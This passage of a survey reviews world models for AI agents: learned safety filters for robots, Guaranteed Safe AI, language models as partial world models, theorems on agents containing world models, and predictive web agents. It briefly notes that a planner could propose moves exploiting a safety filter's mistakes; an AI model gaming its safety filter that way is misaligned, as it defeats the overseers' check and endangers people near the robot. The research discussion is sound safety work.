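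They introduce a measure called the overlap. To compute it, they group similar latent states and actions into cells and find the share of safe moves that fall into a cell with at least one unsafe move. If 40 of 100 safe moves do, a filter that makes one decision per cell has to refuse those 40 to catch every unsafe move in the data. The tested filters can distinguish between moves in the same cell, and the team set each filter to accept about 2% of all unsafe moves.

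| What the filter reads | Overlap | Safe moves refused | Unsafe moves accepted, if the block is the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's latent state | 96–97% | 30% | 15% |
| Latent state trained jointly on labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% |

Joint training helped very little because the prediction task largely determined what the encoder retained, and the block mostly disappeared from the latent state. With the separate encoder, the planner reached 72% of reachable goals, the same as with no filter. The other two filters stopped it so often that it reached only 39% and 32%. The planner hit walls in 6% of episodes with the separate encoder, compared with 0 to 1% with the other two filters and 37% with no filter. These results come from one maze and one world model, so joint training may work better elsewhere.

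The last column of the table also shows that an average guarantee can mislead. The first filter met its 2% limit across all unsafe moves, most of which involved walls, but it accepted 15% of the unsafe moves that involved the block. The limit also applies only to moves drawn at random, as in the recordings. A planner could propose moves that exploit the filter's mistakes, a case Mootz and colleagues leave to future work.

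The original filter has to be retrained for every new kind of failure, so other researchers are making the filters more flexible. In *AnySafe* (2025), a user can show the filter an image of the outcome to avoid. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) replaces the image with a description in words. Other work extends the filters to different robots. *CrossSafe* (2026) works towards one filter for robots with different bodies, and *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) applies the method to walking robots.

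### Guaranteed Safe AI

None of these learned filters comes with a proof that the robot will not fail. The classical theory offers one if the model is exact, but here the world model, the classifier and the value function are all approximations. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests alone will not be enough for powerful AI systems. They point to bridges as a precedent: about a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4%. Their proposal has three components:

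- The world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- The safety specification states in mathematical terms which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

For a self-driving car, the specification might be a ranked set of traffic and safety rules, and the world model would cover the car, the road, the weather and the possible behaviour of other drivers. The verifier would have to show that the car keeps to the rules in every modelled situation, or breaks them with no more than a stated probability. Much like a safety filter, a monitor would check whether the model's assumptions still hold while the car drives, and would hand control to a simpler backup system if they do not.

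Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by the assurance they could provide. A black-box simulator learned from data, the kind that latent safety filters use, is at level 1 of 5. Causal models that human experts have fully audited are at level 3, and models proved consistent with the laws of physics are at level 4.

The main objection is that a proof about a model does not cover what the model leaves out. A verifier could correctly prove that the cart never goes over the edge in a model that assumes a dry floor, but the real cart could still go over if the floor was wet. A proof also does not guarantee safety if the specification is wrong. For example, proving that no cup falls does not rule out scalding someone with the coffee.

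The proposal answers the objection about the model in three ways. First, the model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens as the model gets less reliable. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε per step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. As with compounding error, the guarantee weakens as plans get longer. At ε = 0.001, it is only 37% for 1,000 steps. Someone also has to establish ε, and as the slippery floor shows, it is hard to estimate the probability of an error nobody has thought of.

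The second answer is that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, while a guarantee has to cover every relevant effect of everything the system might do. The model inside a capable AI system may also be impossible to audit. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a model of human behaviour may not be both accurate and interpretable, and suggest proving safety for a set of possible behaviours instead. A larger set makes the proof more trustworthy, but it may leave the system with few actions it can prove safe.

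Their third answer is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and writing them down in a world model at least lets others challenge them. This is the best of the three answers. It justifies writing the model down, but it does not show that anyone can write one good enough for an open-ended setting such as a household. They argue similarly that most other approaches also have to specify what the system should do, and that AI could help to draft and criticise the specifications.

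As of 2026, proofs of this kind for robots with learned world models are still a research goal. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents a vision for the next generation of agents, with world models that are both learned and open to formal analysis, and cites early results on parts of the problem. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that accurate prediction is not enough to establish safety, because errors can also enter through the sensors, memory, planner or later updates.

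The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple advises. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* revises that plan, partly because AI has progressed so quickly. Under one of the programme's calls for proposals, described in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, some teams would build and verify security-critical components and another would attack them. Such components are easier to verify than a household robot because engineers can often state exactly what a piece of software must never do.

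## Which actions are possible: a language model as a partial world model for a robot arm

Most of the commands a robot arm accepts achieve nothing in a given situation. For example, the arm can close its gripper on empty air, or try to lift a block that has another block on top. A planner that leaves such actions out has far fewer outcomes to predict. Researchers at Google DeepMind have used a language model first to list the actions that can work and then to predict what each would do.

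### Affordances and partial models

The psychologist James Gibson coined the term "affordance" for an action that an environment makes possible for a particular animal. Water affords swimming to a fish but not to a land animal. *What can I do here?* (Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a definition for reinforcement learning. It gives each action an intent, the result the action is supposed to have. On a grid of cells, the intent of "move left" is to end up one cell further left. This works in most cells, but an agent next to the left wall stays where it is. The affordances for this intent are therefore the pairings of "move left" with every cell not against that wall.

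Reward plays no part in the definition. A coffee machine affords making coffee even to someone who is about to go to bed.

The agent can then learn a partial model, which predicts outcomes only for pairings on the list. Khetarpal and colleagues prove an upper limit on the reward an agent loses by planning with such a model. One part of the limit shrinks as the agent gathers data and grows with the number of pairings the model covers. The other part grows with the tolerance, which is how far an action's actual result may differ from the intended one. In a test on the grid with unreliable movements, an agent that kept every pairing did nearly as well as possible, and tightening the tolerance made the agent do worse. A shorter list needs less data but can leave out useful actions.

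Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, apply the idea to robot arms and longer actions, such as "pick up the orange block", for which the robot already has a low-level controller. An action o is afforded in state s if

d(P_I(τ | s, o), P(τ | s, o)) ≤ ζ.

Here τ is everything that happens from the start of the action to its end. P_I gives the intended probabilities, P gives the real ones, d measures the distance between them, and ζ is the tolerance. If the robot's hand is right next to a block, "pick up the block" ends with the block in the gripper, so the action is afforded. It is not afforded if the hand is across the room, because the gripper ends up empty.

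The definition does not account for how harmful a failure is. In the cup example, a push succeeds 98% of the time and a grasp 80%. By the distance measure from the 2020 paper (half the sum of the differences in probability), the push is 0.02 from its intent and the grasp is 0.2. A tolerance of 0.1 would keep the push and drop the grasp, even though grasping was the better choice because a fall is so harmful. Redefining the action as "keep grasping until the cup is in place" could bring grasping back, but the list of affordances would still cover only what works, so a planner needs a separate check for harm.

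Some affordances hold across many tasks. An arm can pick up an uncovered red block whether its job is to build a tower or to clear the table, but it can place one block inside another only in the few tasks that have a hollow block of the right size. Khetarpal and colleagues call an affordance robust if its chance of failing in a randomly drawn task is below a set limit. A robot can reuse robust affordances instead of relearning them for each task.

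### How a shorter list shrinks the search

Suppose an arm has 40 actions and a task takes four of them in the right order. There are 40⁴ = 2,560,000 sequences. If only five actions are possible at each step, 5⁴ = 625 sequences remain, about 4,100 times fewer. In general, n actions over L steps give nᴸ sequences, and k possible actions per step give kᴸ. If exactly one sequence solves the task and the planner draws sequences at random, it needs an average of nᴸ tries when drawing from all sequences and kᴸ when drawing only from the possible ones.

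MuZero's legal-move mask has a similar effect at the root of its search, but its list of legal moves comes from the rules of the game. A tabletop robot has no such rules, so Khetarpal and colleagues wrote four in plain English and had a language model apply them. The arm can move a block only if that block is present and has nothing on top of it. It can put a block down on any free spot. The other two rules allow it to put a block on another one if their positions match or overlap enough.

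### The block-moving experiment

A simulated robot arm had to move all the blocks on a table close together. A text-only language model served as the world model. It was given a description of the table, an action and four worked examples, and it predicted the next description. The simulator supplied the true reward, which was 10 for a rewarding state.

The planner had a budget of four simulations. Each one added a new state to the search tree and continued with random actions to a depth of at most ten states. The team compared three versions:

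- The full model could try any action.
- In the partial model, the language model first listed the afforded actions, and the search tried only those.
- The third version was also a partial model, but a program supplied the true affordances.

The table gives the results for three blocks, averaged over four random seeds.

| Version | Search score | Simulations needed | Language-model calls | Steps to finish the task |
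|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.0 | more than 4 | 40 | more than 10 |
| Partial model | 3.75 | 2.75 | 43.25 | 5 |
| Partial model with true affordances | 5.0 | 2.5 | 15.75 | 2 |

Search with the full model never reached a rewarding state within its budget and never finished the task, whereas search with the partial model did both. The partial model needed fewer simulations but slightly more calls to the language model, probably because listing the actions also takes calls. Only the true affordances, which came from a program, reduced the number of calls.

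With five blocks and 40 calls each, the search score was 0.22 for the partial model and 0.09 for the full model. When the arm then acted in the simulator, it earned an average reward of 1.56 (standard deviation 0.45) with the partial model and 0.79 (standard deviation 0.25) with the full one. With seven blocks, the search scores were 0.02 and −0.01, and varied too much between runs to tell the two versions apart. The rewards were 0.21 and −0.84. The partial model's advantage in reward is probably real, but it is based on four runs per version.

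The planning budget also favours the partial model. A planner that can add only four states to its tree, with dozens of actions to choose from, will miss most of the good ones. A larger budget might narrow the gap. The team also did not compare its method with simply asking the language model for a few promising moves. The experiment therefore shows that a shorter list of actions helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from the affordance rules.

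### When the list is wrong

In another test, with three blocks to stack, Khetarpal and colleagues used the simulator itself as the world model, so every prediction was correct. They varied the accuracy of the list of affordances. The arm did better with more accurate lists, and the search failed completely when the lists were badly wrong. A planner uses the model to predict the results of listed actions only, so accurate predictions for other actions cannot help.

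If a list leaves out an action that the task requires, the planner will never succeed, however long it searches. The proposed fix is for the planner to pick, at each step, one of the k listed actions with probability 1 − c and one of the n − k others with a small probability c.

In the earlier example of 40 actions, with five on the list, four steps and c = 0.1, each listed action now has a probability of 0.9 / 5 = 0.18. Each excluded action has a probability of 0.1 / 35, or about 0.003.

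| Actions missing from the list | Tries without the repair | Tries with the repair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 625 | about 950 |
| One of the four | never succeeds | about 60,000 |
| Two of the four | never succeeds | about 3.8 million |

With one action missing, the repaired search is still about 43 times faster than a search over all 40 actions. With two missing, it is slower than the full search, and a larger c would have been better. Because there is no way to tell in advance how bad the list is, Khetarpal and colleagues have the planner draw c at random before each try from 2L + 3 evenly spaced values between 0 and 1. They prove that this takes at most e(2L + 3) times as many tries as the best fixed c for the task, which is a factor of about 30 for four steps. With a good list, the search would then need at most about 19,000 tries, compared with 2.56 million without a list.

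The proof covers a planner that draws whole sequences at random. The block-moving experiments used the lists without this repair.

### The theorem that capable agents contain world models

The language model in these experiments works as a world model because the researchers prompt it to predict. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, argue that a sufficiently capable agent must contain a world model even if nobody trained it to make predictions. Their theorem has these premises:

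- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the whole state, and always chooses the same action given the same history and goal.
- Someone can give the agent goals that consist of several subgoals in order, including either-or goals. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the depth, n.
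- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible is 80% and δ is 0.1, the agent has to succeed at least 72% of the time.

The proof shows how to work out the transition probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose an investigator wants to recover the 80% success rate of a grasp but can only set goals and watch what the agent does first. The investigator gives the agent a choice of two goals. The first is to raise its arm and then succeed in at most r of ten grasps. The second is to lower its arm and then succeed in more than r of ten. A perfect agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve.

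| r | Chance of at most r successes | Chance of more than r | The agent's first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12% | 88% | Lowers its arm |
| 7 | 32% | 68% | Lowers its arm |
| 8 | 62% | 38% | Raises its arm |
| 9 | 89% | 11% | Raises its arm |

The agent switches at r = 8, so the investigator estimates the success rate as 0.8. A less capable agent gives a less precise estimate. With δ = 0.5, it may still lower its arm at r = 8, because 38% is more than half of 62%. It could then switch at r = 9, which would give an estimate of 0.9. More repetitions give a finer estimate but also make the goal deeper.

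Writing p for the true probability and p̂ for the estimate, the theorem's error bound is

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

At a depth of 101 and δ = 0.1, the error for the grasp is at most 0.06. The bound is much less useful for rare events. The cup falls in 2% of pushes, and the error at the same depth can be as large as 0.021, so a model in which the cup never falls is within the bound. That model led the robot to push when it should have grasped. Reducing the maximum error to 0.01 would require competence at goals more than 430 subgoals deep. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent need not learn low-probability transitions.

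They also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results need not contain a world model. It only needs to know which action leads to the best next state, and knowing that does not reveal the probabilities.

In a small experiment, they trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed some goals completely, which violates the fourth premise. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

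Richens and colleagues conclude that any general agent must learn a world model during training, whatever its design. If they are right, LeCun's claim that language models lack a world model can be true only of language models that are not general agents under the theorem's definition.

### The version for afforded actions

No robot is good at everything, so Khetarpal and colleagues weaken the fourth premise. Their agent has to be competent only at tasks it can do with its afforded actions, and it may fail badly at some of those. Regret is the gap between the best possible chance of success and the agent's own. In a randomly drawn task of depth n, the chance that the regret exceeds ζ has to be below δ, which now limits the share of badly failed tasks. Such an agent's policy encodes a partial world model that covers the afforded actions. For ε > 0, its error satisfies

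P(error ≥ φ + ε) ≤ ρ^(nε) / (1 − ρ),

with φ = ½ √((1 + ζ) / (n(1 − ζ))) and ρ = 2√(δ(1 − δ)).

The main term, φ, sets the typical size of the error. For a regret of 0.1:

- At n = 25, φ = ½ √(1.1 / (25 × 0.9)), or about 0.11.
- At n = 100, φ = ½ √(1.1 / (100 × 0.9)), or about 0.055.

Quadrupling the depth therefore halves the error. The theorem defines n as the depth of the task, but in the proof n is the number of times the agent repeats the action, and a task with n repetitions has a depth of 2n + 1. With n as the number of repetitions, φ is about 0.16 at depth 25 and 0.08 at depth 100.

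The other term covers the tasks that the agent fails badly. At n = 100, if these are at most 1% of tasks, the chance that the error exceeds 0.105 is at most 0.04%. If they are up to 10% of tasks, that chance is at most 19%. This calculation assumes that failures are independent, but a robot that misjudges one wobbly stack will probably misjudge similar ones, so the real chance could be higher.

The block-moving experiment showed that a language model can serve as a partial world model when prompted to. It did not test this theorem, because nobody tried to recover transition probabilities from the arm's choices.

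### Do language-model agents meet the premises?

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) objects that no imperfect agent can be competent at every goal. It proves that if an agent is not optimal and chooses deterministically from the current state alone, then for any failure rate below 100% there is some goal, possibly a very deep one, at which it does worse than that rate allows. This is consistent with the theorem, which holds at a fixed depth, but it undercuts the claim that deeper goals can make the recovered model as accurate as one likes. As goals get deeper, such an agent eventually stops meeting the theorem's premise of competence at every goal. Language-model agents also use their history, so the proof does not strictly cover them, though their performance is uneven too.

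Richens and colleagues reply that their proof uses only a small set of about n goals, and that their recipe worked on agents that failed some goals completely. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, also shows that goals with just two alternatives are enough, such as "r successes in a row or s failures in a row".

Lu and colleagues propose to certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. On a shopping site, for example, success may depend on logging in or submitting the checkout form, and it hardly matters what the agent knows about the other pages. For a certified transition, the error is at most

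1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ).

For the falling cup, with n = 100 and δ = 0.1, this comes to 0.009, which is small enough to rule out a model in which the cup never falls. However, their procedure needs the true probability as an input, so it can check what an agent knows about a step engineers already understand but cannot discover an unknown risk. They prove that, outside the certified transitions, any model built from the agent's behaviour must differ from the real environment.

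**A fixed choice of action.** Language-model agents usually sample their output, so the same prompt can lead to different actions. Zhu treats random choice as the standard case for generalist agents. Cifuentes extends the theorem to such agents if δ is below one half, with a somewhat larger error. This limit is needed because an agent that flips a coin between the two goals always succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, even though its choices provide no information.

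A web agent does not see the full state. Cifuentes proves that the theorem still holds when the agent sees only part of the state, but the proof relies on goals with no deadline. An agent can therefore do as well as possible by wandering at random until it reaches the right state. Its only decision is which of the two goals to pursue, and it can achieve a goal without noticing.

The result fails if the goals are defined by what the agent observes. In the extreme case where every state looks the same, an agent can achieve such goals perfectly without having learned anything about the transitions. This matters for web agents because people often judge them by what appears on the screen. An agent can reliably reach a page that shows "booking confirmed" without having learned what else the booking changed.

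In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav assume that someone can reset the environment and bring the agent back to roughly the same situation. Under this assumption, an agent that is optimal on a rich enough set of goals must encode a model that predicts its observations. The assumption can hold for an agent on a test website, which developers can reset, but not for one operating a customer's bank account.

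The original proof assumes that the agent can get back to every state, because it has to return to the same situation and repeat the same action many times. It cannot do this after it has sent an email or deleted the only copy of a folder. The premise fails for irreversible actions, whose consequences an agent most needs to predict. The extensions by Cifuentes, Lu and colleagues, and Khetarpal and colleagues all keep this premise. Resets would get around the problem, but only in a test environment. The theorem also assumes fixed probabilities, but real software changes with every update.

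People don't ask agents to succeed in either at most seven or more than seven of ten attempts. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, accept competence at such goals as a valid assumption but find this class of goals unnatural. They instead calculate how much a policy that is optimal for a single reward function reveals about its environment. If all environments are equally likely beforehand, the policy provides exactly n log₂ m bits of information for n states and m actions, because there are mⁿ possible policies and each is optimal in an equal share of environments.

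With 10 states and 2 actions, a policy that picks one action in each state takes 10 bits to specify, while the full transition probabilities take 180 numbers. Doing one task perfectly therefore requires very little knowledge of the world. The theorem reaches its strong conclusion because it assumes the agent is competent at many different goals.

Together, the extensions handle random choice well and uneven competence fairly well, but they handle hidden state much less well and barely deal with irreversible actions. Researchers have to measure how accurately a given language model predicts websites or terminals, and later sections cover those measurements.

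### Containing a model is not the same as consulting it

Even if an agent met every premise, the theorem would show only that its policy encodes a model. Richens and colleagues say they do not prove that the agent uses this model, for planning or anything else. For example, an agent could look up each action in an enormous table that lists the right one for every goal and history. An investigator could recover the 80% success rate of a grasp from the agent's choices, even though the agent never predicts anything. The theorem cannot distinguish this agent from one that thinks ahead, because the recipe for recovering the model uses only the agent's choices.

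One has to look inside an agent to find out whether it uses a world model. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, change a network's representation of the state and check whether its actions change to match. The block-moving robot doesn't need this test because its search code bases each decision on the model's predictions. An ordinary language-model agent has no such code and may act without predicting anything. Conversely, an agent may have an accurate model of its environment but plan so badly that its choices don't reveal it.

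The model may also lack the causal knowledge that a new situation requires. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent must learn an approximate causal model if it copes with many changes to its environment. An agent needs less causal knowledge to handle new goals in a familiar environment. If two things always change together, the agent can plan well without knowing which causes the other, until a software update makes them change separately.

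Knowing the consequences of its actions does not make an agent safe. To recover the cup's fall rate, the investigator has to offer the agent a choice between two goals, one of them such as "knock the cup over more than twice in 100 pushes", and the agent has to pursue that goal whenever it is the more likely to be achieved. An agent that refuses to knock cups over does not meet the theorem's premise for this transition, so the theorem guarantees knowledge of a harm only in agents that are willing to cause it on request.

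Richens and colleagues see a different benefit for safety. If capable agents contain accurate world models, engineers could extract those models and use them to check plans, even in environments that people do not understand well. Proposals such as Guaranteed Safe AI require a world model, and an extracted one would improve as agents became more capable. But even an environment with only 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities, and using 50 either-or goals to estimate each one would take 100,000 queries. A website has far more states, and Richens and colleagues leave methods that scale to future work.

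## Web agents that predict the next page before they click

Language models are trained on a lot of text about how websites work, so the simplest way to give a web agent a world model is to have its language model predict what a click would do. Researchers first tried this approach on puzzles, using one model both to propose moves and to predict their results.

### RAP: one model proposes and predicts

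*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Reasoning via Planning (RAP), which uses two different prompts to make the same language model act both as the agent, which rates or proposes the next step, and as the world model, which describes the state that would follow. A Monte Carlo tree search, like MuZero's, selects which steps to explore.

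One test used Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging blocks into given stacks. The state was a text description of the blocks. Ordinary code listed the legal moves, and the language model predicted how each would change the state. The search rewarded moves to which the model assigned high probability and states that met more of the goal's conditions.

Hao and colleagues used LLaMA-33B, a small model even by the standards of the time. When it wrote out a plan step by step without searching, it solved 17% of the puzzles that need two moves, 2% of those that need four and none that need six. With 20 rounds of search, it solved 100%, 88% and 42%. When the team instead sampled ten plans per puzzle and accepted any that worked, the success rates were only 23%, 7% and 0%, so extra attempts alone do not explain the gain. LLaMA-33B with RAP averaged 64%, compared with 48% for the much stronger GPT-4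 without search.

RAP's advantage was smaller in school mathematics, where a step is a sub-question and the state is the set of answers so far. It solved 48.6% of the problems, compared with 46.8% for a majority vote over ten ordinary attempts.

Blocksworld is an easy case for a text world model because a few sentences describe the whole state, every move has one fixed result, and a program can determine which moves are legal. On a website, the agent sees only part of the state, and the rest is on a server.

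### WebDreamer: a shopping task step by step

Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, applied world models to websites with an agent called WebDreamer. They reasoned that because designers make web pages predictable for people, a model trained on large amounts of web text should be able to predict them too. GPT-4o performs every task in the agent, with a separate prompt for each and no extra training.

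Here is one round of the loop for an agent that is looking for a disk in an online shop:

1. **Propose.** GPT-4o sees a screenshot of the page and samples several possible actions. It suggests clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" or typing "Disk" into a text box. Another prompt filters out actions that are clearly irrelevant.
2. **Predict.** For each remaining action, GPT-4o describes what would change on the page. It predicts that "Electronics" would open three subcategories, one of them "Computers & Accessories". With a horizon of two, it then imagines clicking that subcategory and describes the next change.
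3. **Score.** GPT-4o rates each imagined sequence as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). WebDreamer averages several ratings. If three ratings for "Electronics" were on track, on track and complete, the score would be (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.67.
4. **Act.** The agent carries out only the first action of the best sequence, in this case the click on "Electronics". It then looks at the real page and starts again.

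This is model predictive control with sentences in place of latent vectors. The score measures progress towards the user's goal and does not include a separate estimate of harm. SafePred, a predictive guardrail covered later, adds one.

Gu and colleagues tested WebDreamer on VisualWebArena, a set of 910 tasks on three websites that researchers run on their own machines. They compared WebDreamer with a reactive agent, which picks each action without looking ahead, and with an agent that searches by clicking through the site. All three agents used GPT-4o.

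| | Reactive agent | WebDreamer | Search on the live site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, all tasks | 18% | 24% | 26% |
| Success, easy tasks | 29% | 37% | 42% |
| Success, medium tasks | 16% | 24% | 22% |
| Success, hard tasks | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Actions per shopping task | 4.5 | 4.5 | 11.4 |
| Time per shopping task | 88 s | 179 s | 786 s |

WebDreamer outperformed the reactive agent by a margin too large to be chance. It did worse than live search, but that difference could be chance. WebDreamer cost about $1 per task.

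Live search also has to reset the whole website and repeat its earlier clicks whenever it goes back to try another branch. Nobody can reset a real shop after the agent has confirmed a purchase. Searching predicted pages avoids this problem, although Gu and colleagues measured success and speed, not how often each agent did something harmful.

The evidence from real websites is weaker. On Mind2Web-live, which has 104 tasks across 69 sites, success rose from 22.1% to 25.0%, or from 23 tasks to 26. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

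The team also tested a version without the prediction step on 100 shopping tasks, having GPT-4o score the candidate actions directly. This version did slightly better than the reactive agent but fell well short of WebDreamer. Most of WebDreamer's gain therefore came from describing each action's outcome before scoring it, rather than from considering several actions.

### Why it looks only one step ahead

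WebDreamer's main results use a horizon of one step. At a horizon of three, the version that describes changes did worse than the reactive agent. To look further ahead, GPT-4o has to propose a second action on a page that exists only as a description, and it tended to propose whatever would finish the task, even if the predicted page had no button for it.

Gu and colleagues also had GPT-4o predict the next page's full HTML or its accessibility tree, a text outline of the page's buttons, links and other elements. At horizons below three, all the formats worked about equally well, and the short descriptions used fewer tokens (the word fragments that language models process). At a horizon of three, the short descriptions did worst. They do not list what is on the page, so the model has to infer it by applying each predicted change to the original screenshot.

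RAP could search several moves deep because code supplied the legal moves in every imagined state. WebDreamer had no such list.

### Training a model on the changes alone

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) doubted that language models could predict web pages well without training. In *Web Agents with World Models*, they showed four models a page and an action and asked which of two similar pages came next. The models averaged 55%, compared with 50% for guessing, and people did far better. Accurate predictions would help, though. When GPT-4o had to pick the right action from ten, its accuracy was 53% without the resulting pages and 73% when it could see the real ones.

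Chae and colleagues therefore trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, as a text world model. An agent collected about 14,000 transitions on WebArena, a set of test websites similar to VisualWebArena. The team then prepared the training data in three steps:

1. A program matches the elements of the page before the action with those of the page after it, using their names, types and positions.
2. It lists which elements the action added, deleted or updated.
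3. A language model turns the list into a short description, and the world model learns to predict that description from the user's instruction, the old page and the action.

The average accessibility tree is about 4,000 tokens long, and most of it stays the same after a click. If a click changes 80 of those tokens, a model that copies the old page gets 98% of the new one right without learning anything about the click. Training the model to predict a description of the changes removes the part it could copy, so the training signal comes from the action's effects.

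When the agent runs, it samples 20 actions, keeps the three most frequent and predicts the change each would cause. Another trained model then scores the predicted outcomes. The team used 200 WebArena tasks to test how much each part contributed, with GPT-4o-mini choosing the candidate actions.

| What the scoring model sees | Success |
|---|---|
| Changes predicted by the trained model | 22.0% |
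| No prediction, only the page and the action | 18.0% |
| Changes predicted by GPT-4o-mini without training | 17.5% |
| Whole page predicted by a trained model | 14.5% |

With 200 tasks, the four-point gap between the first two rows could be chance. The agent succeeded on 44 tasks when the model predicted changes and 29 when it predicted whole pages, a larger gap but only just large enough to be convincing. In WebDreamer, GPT-4o did equally well with either format at short horizons, so whole pages may be a problem mainly for a small model that has to learn from them.

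With GPT-4o choosing the candidates, the predictions raised success across all 812 WebArena tasks from 12.8% to 16.6%. Live search reached 19.2% from a higher baseline of 15.0%, so the two methods gained about the same amount. The predictive agent took 140 seconds per task, while live search took 748 seconds and cost nearly seven times as much in model calls.

The world model helped less on unfamiliar websites and subject areas. On Mind2Web, a set of recorded web sessions, adding it to an existing agent raised success from 15.3% to 25.4% on new tasks, but only from 6.2% to 8.5% on new websites and from 9.5% to 10.1% in new subject areas.

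These success rates are dated, because both web studies used models from 2024. A stronger model may predict pages better but also need the predictions less. In a 2026 test with GPT-5.4-mini, described below, a world model did not change the average success rate, although that test used text games instead of websites.

### When the agent treats an invented page as real

Chae and colleagues examined 50 flawed predictions by their trained model. Of these, 42% included nonexistent content, such as products the shop does not sell. Another 26% were wrong about how the page works. For example, the model predicted correct search results although the agent had not deleted the old text from the search box. A further 24% were true but too vague to be useful.

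An invented state is most harmful when later steps build on it. Song and Cai (2026), in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, give the example of an agent that tries to open a door and predicts that the door is now open. The door is still closed, but the agent plans its route through the next room. When it can't get in, it may keep trusting its prediction and look for the fault elsewhere.

The same could happen in the online shop. An agent might click "Add to cart" before choosing a required storage size. If it then assumes the disk is in the cart, it goes on to the checkout and may take several steps trying to fix a payment form that fails because the cart is empty.

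WebDreamer looks at the real page after every click, which gives it some protection against invented states. An invented state can mislead one choice, but the next starts from fresh evidence. This protection fails if the page does not show the fact in question, or if the agent's record of its actions contains the mistake. It also doesn't help if the first action cannot be undone.

According to Li and colleagues, text world models can help a running agent with planning, verification and adaptation. WebDreamer uses its world model for planning. Of the three fixes that follow, one verifies predictions, one adapts the world model, and one trains the agent itself to forecast better.

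### Checking the prediction against a second model

Song and Cai's system, Hybrid-WM, compares the agent's prediction with that of a small network trained on real transitions. It does this before the action runs, so it does not check either prediction against the live environment.

The system represents a task as a graph of subtasks, each marked as pending, active, completed, failed or skipped. At every step, four things happen:

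1. The small network predicts the result, the risk and the long-term value of each available action. It passes a shortlist to the agent with the most valuable and the riskiest actions.
2. The agent, a language model, chooses an action and predicts which subtasks will change.
3. The system compares the set of changes the agent predicts, A, with the set the network predicts, B, by computing C = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.
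4. If C is high, the action goes ahead. If it is moderate, the system raises the action's estimated risk. If it is low, the agent has to reconsider.

Suppose the agent predicts that confirming an order will complete both "payment" and "shipping", while the network predicts that only "payment" will change. Their predictions share one of the two changes, so C = 0.5.

In the main experiment, Hybrid-WM had a success rate of 83.8%, compared with 66.8% for an agent that replans after each step. The share of subtasks whose predicted status was wrong fell from 20.5% to 7.9%. But these figures come from a program that imitates GPT-4o-mini, including how it responds to corrections, so they depend on how well that program was calibrated.

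Song and Cai also ran the real GPT-4o-mini on the same four kinds of task. The check reduced wrong statuses from 17.6% to 3.5% and used about 20% more tokens, but success was 100% with or without it. The agent saw the true state after each action, which was evidently enough to recover from its false predictions. On a harder task, finding a path through a database of facts, the check raised success from 83.3% to 87.2%, although 80% of the predicted statuses were still wrong.

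The method would be hard to use on an open website, where nobody can list all the subtasks and their statuses in advance. It also cannot detect an error that both models make, the same weakness UNISafe's networks had on the slippery road.

### Learning from each wrong prediction

A website can change after its world model has finished training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, deal with this by giving the world model a memory that grows while the agent works. Their system, WorldEvolver, leaves the language model's weights unchanged and adds three parts:

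- One memory stores each real observation, the action and what followed. Before predicting, the world model receives the five stored cases whose actions share the most words with the new one.
- Another memory stores rules. When a prediction turns out wrong, a language model compares it with the real result and writes a general rule. The rule gains or loses weight as later results support or contradict it.
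- A filter hides predictions in which the world model has low confidence. The confidence is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, it is (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5)^(1/3), or 0.71. With a threshold of 0.8, the agent would not see this prediction.

The agent drafts an action, sees the predicted result if it passes the filter, and then makes its final choice. Unlike WebDreamer, it doesn't compare the predicted results of several candidate actions.

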